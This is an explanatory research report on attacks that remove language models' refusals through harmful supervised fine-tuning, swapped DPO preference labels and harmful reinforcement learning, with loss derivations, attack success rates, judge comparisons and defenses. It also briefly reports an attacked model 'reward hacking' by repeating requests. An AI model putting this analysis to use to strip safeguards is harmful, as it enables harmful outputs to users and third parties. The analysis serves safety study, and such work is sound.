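# Attacks that reverse preferences or reward harm in language model training

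## Safety training and the three kinds of training signal

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. It gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on a very large body of text. Pretraining does not make the model selective about what it will help with, so developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

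Further training can also remove the refusals. The simplest way is harmful supervised fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model on harmful requests paired with written harmful answers. Two later attacks reverse the developer's own methods. In preference reversal, the attacker swaps the labels for which of two answers is better. In harmful reinforcement learning, the attacker gives harmful answers the higher scores. Both attacks use the ordinary training formulas, so this report explains those formulas first.

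### How a model comes to refuse

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the widely copied method that OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings, using 33,000 prompts. In the last step, the language model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the second model scored its answers. The contractors prioritized helpfulness during training, even for harmful requests. Later developers used the same steps but treated refusals as the right answer to such requests.

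Safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of a model's replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2 and Gemma models with and without safety training. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the replies of the plain pretrained Llama-2-7B to begin with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. The pretrained model could already continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training can succeed just by making the opening words more likely. Consistent with this, the two models' token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens.

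Training stops there because human demonstrators do not write answers that start to comply and then refuse, and because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that a low score could discourage.

Fine-tuning can quickly undo a change this shallow. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, to 76.4% after four and to 87.9% after six. The model's predictions again changed most for the opening tokens. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects other explanations for this fragility. One is that refusal depends on a small fraction of the network's neurons, another is that it depends on a single direction in the network's internal activations, and a third is that fine-tuning lets a model revert toward its pretraining behavior.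 These explanations can all be true, and none of them proves that safety training has to be shallow. Qi and colleagues made models more resistant to some attacks by training them on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

### Demonstrations

In supervised fine-tuning the trainer supplies prompts together with finished answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. The standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

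$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the written answer, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The dataset is $D$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The model's weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the set of probabilities the model gives with those weights.

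With natural logarithms, a token to which the model assigns probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The tokens the model finds least likely therefore have the strongest effect on training. When a safety-trained model is trained on a compliant answer to a harmful request, these tokens are at the start of the answer, where Qi and colleagues found the largest losses. The formula treats every token of the demonstration as correct and includes no worse answer for comparison.

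### Comparisons and the KL penalty

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The marks are noisy even when labelers act in good faith. OpenAI's training contractors, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

To turn marks into numbers, trainers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of the preferred answer $y_w$ beating the rejected answer $y_l$ depends on the gap between their scores:

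$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Scores of 2 and 1 give the better answer a 73% chance of winning. So do scores of 12 and 11. A reward model is a network with weights $\phi$ that learns such scores from the pairs by minimizing

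$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A reward model alters nothing in the language model by itself. The usual next step is to train the language model toward high scores, with a brake:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

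The KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty limits how far training moves the model from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by $\beta$. Suppose an answer earns a score of 1, the trained model gives it four times as often as the reference model does, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty for that answer is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which reduces the score to 0.86.

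Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a model that drifts far away can get high scores for bad answers. The penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto one high-scoring reply. It applies whatever the reference model is like, so if the starting model refuses harmful requests, the penalty discourages moving away from refusal.

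The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The derivation is short. For any score $r$, the best solution to the penalized objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$\pi^*$ is the ideal trained model, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, because it sums over every possible answer. But one can solve the equation for the score, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in the language model's own probabilities. Write $q_\theta(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid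 x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which tells how many times as likely answer $y$ is under the trained model as under the reference model. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log q_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log q_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on every pair is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1 and training makes the preferred answer twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket inside $\sigma$ becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, $\sigma$ of that is 0.8, and the loss drops to 0.22. The size of each update is proportional to $\sigma$ of the negative of the bracket, which falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in this example, so pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the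 model could degenerate.

In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimization (DPO) was at least as effective as the reinforcement learning it replaces. The trainer supplies only a starting model and pairs of answers, with the preferred answer in each pair marked. The formula does not evaluate the content of the answers, so the marks alone determine which answer the model learns to prefer, and swapping them reverses that preference.

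### Scores

In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies prompts and a grader. The model being trained writes its own answers, called rollouts, and the grader scores them. The grader may be a reward model or a simple program, such as one that checks whether a sum is correct. Each update makes high-scoring rollouts more likely.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the standard algorithm for years. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sets it out, PPO maximizes

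$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

The loss is the negative of this quantity. Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the rollout, and the ratio $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ measures how much more likely token $t$ has become since then. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected from that token on. Clipping keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 and an advantage of 1, a token that has become 1.5 times as likely contributes only 1.2, so raising its probability further in the same update doesn't increase the objective. The KL penalty subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$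 from each token's reward before PPO computes any advantage.

"Better than expected" requires an expectation, and PPO gets it from a value model, a second network of roughly the language model's size that has to train alongside it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without one. The model writes a group of $G$ rollouts $y_1,\dots,y_G$ for the same prompt, the grader scores them $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each rollout's advantage is its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

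$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Take four attempts at an arithmetic problem, of which one is right and scores 1 while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four attempts had failed, every distance from the mean would be zero and the scores would have taught the model nothing. A rare success earns a strong push, but it has to occur at least once. The full objective is PPO's with a group average and the KL penalty moved out of the reward. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

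$$u_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

With $u_i$ as the mean of these contributions over all tokens of rollout $i$, GRPO maximizes

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{u_1+u_2+\dots+u_G}{G}\right]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over prompts and groups of rollouts, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio as before for token $t$ of rollout $i$. A rollout's score is meaningful only relative to the others in its group, so trainers often draw far more samples per prompt than with PPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt. Its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

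### Given text and the model's own rollouts

| Signal | Method | What the trainer supplies | Text the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts and written answers | Someone else's answers |
| Comparisons | DPO | Prompts and preference pairs | Answers fixed before training starts |
| Scores | PPO, GRPO | Prompts and a grader | The model's own current rollouts |

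The source of the training answers, shown in the last column, matters as much as the signal itself. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward the content, style and mistakes of a written answer, even one quite unlike anything the model would produce. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own rollouts, so it mostly changes the likelihood of answers the model can already give. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer over many tries but not the chance that at least one try was right, which suggests that training promoted good answers the model could already give. This result comes from one small model on school and competition mathematics in 2024, so it supports only a tendency. In a separate comparison, training on filtered samples from the model being trained beat training on filtered samples from the starting model, but the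 gap opened only late in training, once the two models had drifted apart.

The kind of training signal affects how much work an attacker must do. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *HarmRLVR* that harmful supervised fine-tuning needs complete harmful answers, which someone must write or extract from an uncensored model, whereas harmful reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a grader.

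### The 2023 baseline

In October 2023, two groups showed that harmful supervised fine-tuning is a practical attack. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples with the ordinary supervised loss. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after training on 10 examples, which cost under $0.20, and to 91.8% after 100. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and 80.0% with 100. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had not just memorized a few bad answers.

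In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained eight open models from five organizations, using 100 examples and one hour on a single graphics processor. The models broke the rules on between 0% and 25.5% of test questions before the attack, and on at least 98% afterwards, although the test used three categories of harm that the training examples had left out. The eight included Llama-2 models, on which Meta had used about 100,000 safety examples. The attack barely changed the models' scores on general benchmarks.

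In 2023, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on Alpaca, a harmless set of everyday instructions. The rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Some loss of refusals therefore comes from fine-tuning itself. A study needs a harmless training run for comparison before it can attribute its whole effect to harmful labels or harmful rewards.

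### Holding the weights or renting the training

The two models that Qi and colleagues attacked correspond to two kinds of attacker. The first kind has the model's weights, as anyone can with Llama-2, which is available to download. This attacker chooses the loss, the grader and the strength of the KL penalty, and nobody else inspects the data. Against this attacker, the only defenses that can still work are those the developer built into the weights before release.

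The researchers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's service. They uploaded examples and chose the number of passes over the data, which was the only setting they controlled, and OpenAI trained the model on its own machines. They could use the finished model but never received its weights. A provider that runs such a service can inspect the data, test the result and shut off access. The service may also let outsiders fine-tune a proprietary model that they could not download.

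For years, fine-tuning services offered only supervised fine-tuning. Some companies now sell reinforcement fine-tuning, in which customers supply prompts and a grader and the provider trains the model. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's and Amazon Bedrock's products and Thinking Machines' Tinker among the services open to misuse. An attack that works on downloaded weights may not work on these services, because it may depend on an option that the provider does not offer.

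### Counting successes

Nearly every result in this field comes as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, as a stated judge decides. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, a judge $H(x,y)$ scores how far answer $y$ fulfills harmful request $x$, and an answer counts once its score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Over $N$ test requests,

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[H(x_i,y_i)\ge\tau\big]$$

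where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The model under attack appears in this formula only through its answers. The requests, the judge and the threshold are all the researcher's choice.

The choice of judge can change the measured result by more than the effect under study. Qi and colleagues ran five judges over the same answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo after the 100-example attack. GPT-4 gave 91.8% of them the top harm score, and a search for refusal phrases classified 90.9% as non-refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.3%, and Perspective, a toxicity detector, flagged 1.8%. The last two look for abusive or explicit language, which calmly worded dangerous instructions may not contain.

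Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, systematically compared eight judges on 1,040 answers that two Llama models gave under a prompt-based attack. On one set of 1-to-5 ratings, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did. Human labels showed almost no difference between the two models, but two automated judges disagreed about which was more vulnerable. The survey *SoK* (2025) reports that one judge's verdicts on the same saved answers differed by 71 to 87 percentage points, depending on whether it was given the original harmful request or the disguised version sent to the model.

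Researchers disagree about how far to trust language models as judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked them against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that on attacked outputs they were on average only slightly better than chance and tended to overstate the attacks' success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), however, found that with the same underlying model, judging schemes that break the question into parts agreed with people much better than a single overall verdict did. One of the better schemes comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which scores whether an answer is useful as well as whether the model was willing, because many jailbroken models comply and then write nonsense. Fine-tuned models usually face plain requests, so disguised prompts should be less of a problem when evaluating them, but willing, useless answers are still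 just as much of a problem.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, name two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They discuss prompt attacks and set fine-tuning aside, but the 2023 baseline fails their first condition. After fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, Qi and colleagues measured a success rate of 80.0% and Yang and colleagues measured 98.5%. These rates don't show which attack was stronger, because the two groups measured success differently. Qi and colleagues counted top ratings from GPT-4 across 11 categories of harm, while Yang and colleagues used 200 questions in three categories, with a rule-based filter for refusals and a manual check.

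Comparisons within one study, under one judge, are more reliable, at least when the gap is wide. Under all eight judges that Wan and colleagues tested, an attack on the models' internal activations outperformed the prompt-based one, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points depending on the judge.

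## What swapping preference pairs does to direct preference optimization

In full preference reversal, an attacker swaps the preferred and rejected labels on every pair in a preference dataset, then runs direct preference optimization (DPO) without changing the prompts, the answers or the loss formula. A typical safety pair has a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one, so the swapped data favor the harmful answer. In published tests, this weakened refusals but was much less reliable at producing useful harmful answers. The loss formula accounts for a good part of that difference.

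### How a swap changes the loss

Let $y_s$ be the refusal (s for safe) and $y_h$ the harmful answer. The DPO loss depends on the pair only through its margin,

$$m_\theta=\beta\log q_\theta(y_s)-\beta\log q_\theta(y_h)$$

where $q_\theta(y)$ is again the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. With the developer's marks, the loss on this pair is $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$. Swapping the marks exchanges the two terms, so the margin changes sign and the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(-m_\theta)$. Since $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m)=e^{m}$, the two losses differ by exactly the margin:

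$$-\log\sigma(-m_\theta)=-\log\sigma(m_\theta)+m_\theta$$

The two gradients therefore differ by the gradient of the margin, which is

$$\nabla m_\theta=\beta\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)\big)$$

The reference model is fixed, so it drops out of $\nabla m_\theta$. The gradient of the loss is $-\sigma(-m_\theta)\nabla m_\theta$ with the original preference labels and $\sigma(m_\theta)\nabla m_\theta$ with the swapped ones. These two gradients always point in opposite directions.

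*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this identity to study attackers who can change labels but not add data. Its main analysis covers log-linear models, in which each answer has a fixed list of numerical features and the model learns one weight per feature. In these models, $\nabla m_\theta$ stays the same throughout training, so an attacker can calculate in advance how a swap will affect the gradient. The identity is also exact for neural networks, but the vector changes as the weights change.

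The margin is zero at the start of training, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69, whether or not the pair is swapped. At that point, the gradients for the original and swapped pairs have the same size and opposite signs. This is true however strongly the model refuses, because the margin measures only how far the model has moved since training began. A model that refuses a request 99.99% of the time therefore starts with the same loss on the swapped pair as a model that never refuses it.

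### Random noise and harmful demonstrations

Labelers also swap marks by accident. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, separate such errors, which come from mistakes and limited expertise, from swaps that an attacker chooses. The loss formula makes the difference between noise and full reversal easy to see. If each mark is wrong with probability $p$, the average loss on a pair is

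$$-\log\sigma(m_\theta)+p\,m_\theta$$

and it is lowest at a margin of $\log\big((1-p)/p\big)$. With a quarter of the marks wrong, that is log 3, or 1.10. The data still favor the refusal, only less strongly. With half of them wrong the best margin is zero and the marks teach nothing. With all of them wrong there is no best margin, and training keeps pushing toward the harmful answer. Random noise destroys the information in the marks, while full reversal keeps all of it and changes its sign.

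Full reversal also differs from harmful supervised fine-tuning on the same answers. Each step of reversed DPO raises the log-probability of the harmful answer and lowers that of the refusal, both with weight $\beta\sigma(m_\theta)$. This weight shrinks toward zero as the margin moves in the attacker's favor, which slows training. Supervised fine-tuning only raises the log-probability of the harmful answer, and its formula has no weight that shrinks as training proceeds.

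Maximizing the developer's original loss would move the model in the same direction as swapping the pairs, but with a weight of $\beta\sigma(-m_\theta)$, which grows as the model gets worse instead of shrinking. An experiment in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) suggests why a shrinking weight matters. The researchers trained models only to make their own refusals less likely, with no preferred answer to move toward, and the models degenerated until the researchers slowed the training down.

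### A worked example

Suppose a model gives a particular refusal a log-probability of −20 and a particular harmful answer −60. Each value is a sum over all the tokens in the answer, so low values are normal. For example, twenty tokens with a probability of 37% each add up to about −20. The refusal is $e^{40}$, or about 235 quadrillion, times as likely as the harmful answer.

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and reversed DPO moves the refusal's log-probability from −20 to −30 and the harmful answer's from −60 to −40, the margin in the harmful answer's favor is 0.1 × (20 + 10) = 3. The loss falls from 0.69 to −log σ(3), or about 0.05, so by the training objective the model has learned this pair almost perfectly. But the refusal is still $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the harmful answer.

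| State of the model | Refusal | Harmful answer | Margin for the harmful answer | Reversed DPO loss | Supervised loss on the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −60 | 0 | 0.69 | 60 |
| After reversed DPO | −30 | −40 | 3 | 0.05 | 40 |
| Same margin, both answers fall | −60 | −70 | 3 | 0.05 | 70 |
| Tie between the answers | −35 | −35 | 4 | 0.02 | 35 |

The last column gives the supervised loss, summed over tokens. It is still 40 after reversed DPO, so supervised training would still make large updates at a point where reversed DPO has nearly stopped. The weight on each DPO update has fallen from 0.5$\beta$ to 0.047$\beta$. Reversed DPO could still reach the tie and pass it, since its loss never reaches zero. But a trainer who watches the loss has little reason to continue, because a drop from 0.05 to 0.02 looks trivial.

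In general, the harmful answer overtakes the refusal only when the margin exceeds $\beta$ times the initial gap in log-probability, here 0.1 × 40 = 4. A stronger tendency to refuse raises this threshold without changing the starting loss, and a smaller $\beta$ lowers the threshold. At a $\beta$ of 0.01, the same shift in log-probability would give a margin of only 0.3 and a loss of 0.55, and the updates would stay large. Consistent with this, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* that models became easier to corrupt as $\beta$ fell. However, they swapped only a small share of the labels, and they attribute the result to the model's greater freedom to move away from its reference.

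In the third row of the table, both answers have become less likely, even the harmful one, but the loss is 0.05, the same as in the row above. This is because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes.

### Where the lost probability goes

Outcomes like the third row are common in ordinary DPO with correct labels. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall in log-probability on test data.

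The logarithm is part of the cause. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss can keep shrinking as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the preferred answer. Lowering an answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 changes its logarithm by 2.3, while raising another's by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.509, changes its logarithm by only 0.018. The loss therefore falls far more when training suppresses an unlikely answer than when it promotes a likely one.

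In the worked example, the two answers together start with about two billionths of the model's total probability. The refusal loses nearly all of its share, and the harmful answer gains only about two billionths of what the refusal loses. The rest goes to answers that are not in the data. Some of these are refusals worded differently, some are harmful and some are nonsense, and the loss on this pair does not depend on which of them gain probability.

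*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) partly explains where the lost probability goes. When a training step makes one output less likely, most of the freed probability goes to whichever other output was already the most likely. This concentration is stronger the less likely the suppressed output was. The thesis calls this the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured it on Pythia-410M, a small open model, using Anthropic's preference data with the labels intact. The log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected answers by 26.35, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. When Mouiche and Bahi weakened the push against rejected answers that were already very unlikely, the log-probability of the preferred answers rose by between 1.2 and 1.3 instead. Excessive suppression of rejected answers therefore appears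 to be a cause of the fall in the preferred answers' probability.

With a reversed pair, training suppresses the refusal. The refusal starts out likely, so the squeezing should be mild at first and get worse as the refusal becomes less likely. In a safety-trained model, the most likely alternative may well be another refusal or a hedge that neither refuses nor helps. This is a prediction from the theory, since both works studied correctly labeled data, but it matches what researchers have seen in models after reversed DPO.

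Displacement can also help the attacker. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time with one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Their explanation is that each update moves the model along the difference between the two answers' internal representations. If the answers mean nearly the same thing, subtracting one representation from the other removes what they share, and the remainder can point toward an unrelated or opposite word.

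They then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers that each model had generated itself. The pairs were labeled correctly, with refusals always ranked above compliant answers. The refusal rate still dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model was used to pick the preferred one. Picking between those refusals at random gave similar results.

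A model that refuses less after training on swapped pairs might also have refused less after training on the same pairs unswapped. To attribute the drop to the swap, a researcher needs a control run with the original labels, in addition to the fine-tuning run on harmless data that any study of lost refusals needs.

Displacement is probably not the main reason why reversed DPO falls short, however, at least when each pair has one refusal and one harmful answer. Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts how badly a pair will cause displacement. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal activation vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

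$$\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

where the first term measures how similar the two sums are and the second is the squared length of $H_w$. Higher scores mean more displacement. In their tests on general preference data, the ranking by this score matched the severity of displacement for every model, and pairs with low scores made the preferred answers more likely. A version adjusted for answer length ranked pairs of two refusals, or of two compliant answers, above pairs with one of each.

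Swapping the marks doesn't change the first term, but it replaces the size of the refusal's sum in the second term with the size of the harmful answer's sum. Longer answers tend to have larger sums, and a detailed harmful answer is usually longer than a refusal, so the swap should lower the score. By this reasoning, a reversed safety pair is less prone to displacement than the original. The second row of the table, where the harmful answer becomes more likely but not by enough, is therefore a better guess than the third. It remains a guess because Razin and colleagues didn't test reversed pairs.

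### Tests of full reversal

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, tested full reversal. They collected 390 unsafe questions in 13 categories, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and marked the harmful answer as preferred. They trained four safety-trained open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with six methods, including DPO. They then tested the resulting models on 1,900 other unsafe questions, using a vote of three classifiers to decide whether each answer was unsafe. The paper places DPO in the second tier of attacks in one passage but calls it largely ineffective at every dataset size in another.

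Zhang and colleagues looked inside the models with the logit lens, a technique that reads off which word a network would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Their main example is Google's Gemma 2, which they gave a single violent question. In the original model, the deeper layers consistently produced words such as "apologize" and "sorry". After reversed DPO, they instead produced words of hesitation, such as "not" and "sure", but no harmful content. After training with ORPO, a method that combines a preference term with a supervised term on the preferred answer, the deeper layers produced words that belonged to a harmful answer.

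Zhang and colleagues conclude that reversed DPO lowers the probability of refusing but gives the model no token-by-token guidance toward a harmful answer. The second claim is slightly too strong, because the DPO gradient contains the supervised gradient on the harmful answer, multiplied by $\beta$ and by a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. This guidance fades once the margin is large, and in the worked example it fades before the harmful answer has caught up. The comparison with ORPO supports this reading, since ORPO's supervised term does not fade in the same way. The evidence is thin, though, because Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to all four models but based their account on a single question and mainly on Gemma 2, the most resistant of the four.

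Liu and colleagues saw a different failure in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which after their DPO attack often repeated the harmful request instead of answering it. The attack success rate was 42.4%. They describe the repetition as reward hacking, meaning the model satisfies the training objective without doing what the trainer wanted. Displaced probability could plausibly shift to repetition, because repeating the request isn't a refusal and shares vocabulary with the harmful answer that training favors.

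A third test tracked log-probabilities during reversed DPO. The paper on train-time adversarial attacks introduces PATCHER, a defense that prepares a model for harmful supervised fine-tuning by simulating it during safety training. When the researchers attacked the defended model with reversed DPO, the log-probability of its refusals dropped sharply after 500 steps, while that of the harmful answers did not stabilize. PATCHER had kept refusals likely under a supervised attack, so the researchers infer that the two losses move a model's weights in different directions. They measured the attack's success only after a further round of harmful supervised fine-tuning. The success rates of over 40% therefore reflect both attacks, and reversed DPO may have done little more than make refusals less likely.

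These tests all show that reversed DPO suppresses refusals more reliably than it produces harmful answers. Only the PATCHER study tracked the log-probabilities of both refusals and harmful answers, the comparison the worked example depends on, and it used models that the researchers had safety-trained themselves rather than released chat models.

### Whether the harmful text already exists

An attacker who reverses preferences seems not to need to write anything harmful. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes the usual safety data for DPO as pairs in which the rejected answer can contain harmful or prohibited content and the preferred answer can contain a refusal. An attacker with such a dataset already has the harmful text and only needs to swap the labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues took 42,537 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public preference data and swapped some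 of the labels without writing any new answers. For PATCHER, the harmful answers came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and the model under attack generated the refusals.

Swapping preference pairs can train a model to give harmful answers if the dataset is suitable, but not every preference dataset is. When a developer generates both answers with a model that already refuses well, neither may be harmful. In the data that Razin and colleagues generated, most pairs held two refusals, and swapping those only teaches the model to prefer the other refusal. For their main test, Zhang and colleagues used jailbreak prompts to get new harmful answers from ChatGPT and checked them by hand, rather than relying on existing pairs.

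The quality of the rejected answers limits what a model can learn from reversed preferences. Zhang and colleagues note that alignment datasets typically guarantee only that the preferred answer is more benign than the rejected one. A rejected answer may be a mild lapse, a clumsy half-refusal or a vague, unhelpful reply. Some rejected answers are machine-made. For one safety dataset, *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) describes taking them from a more weakly aligned model because the model under study tended to refuse some of the requests. The accuracy of such answers is limited by the model that wrote them, and nobody selected them for their usefulness to a criminal.

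The mathematics points to the same limit. If the original marks reflect a hidden score $r(x,y)$, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the swapped marks reflect $-r(x,y)$. The ideal result of full reversal is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to". This model favors whatever the labelers liked least. In a dataset of refusals and competent harmful answers, that is competent harm. In a dataset where labelers also marked down answers for being rude, garbled or off the subject, reversal promotes those faults as well. It also starts from the reference model's own probabilities, so an answer that the model almost never gives needs a very low score to become common.

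Pathmanathan and colleagues scored their corrupted models partly with a reward model trained on the original labels, counting lower scores as greater success. This measure can count an attack as successful when the answers are merely bad rather than harmful. They also had GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5 and found the two measures consistent.

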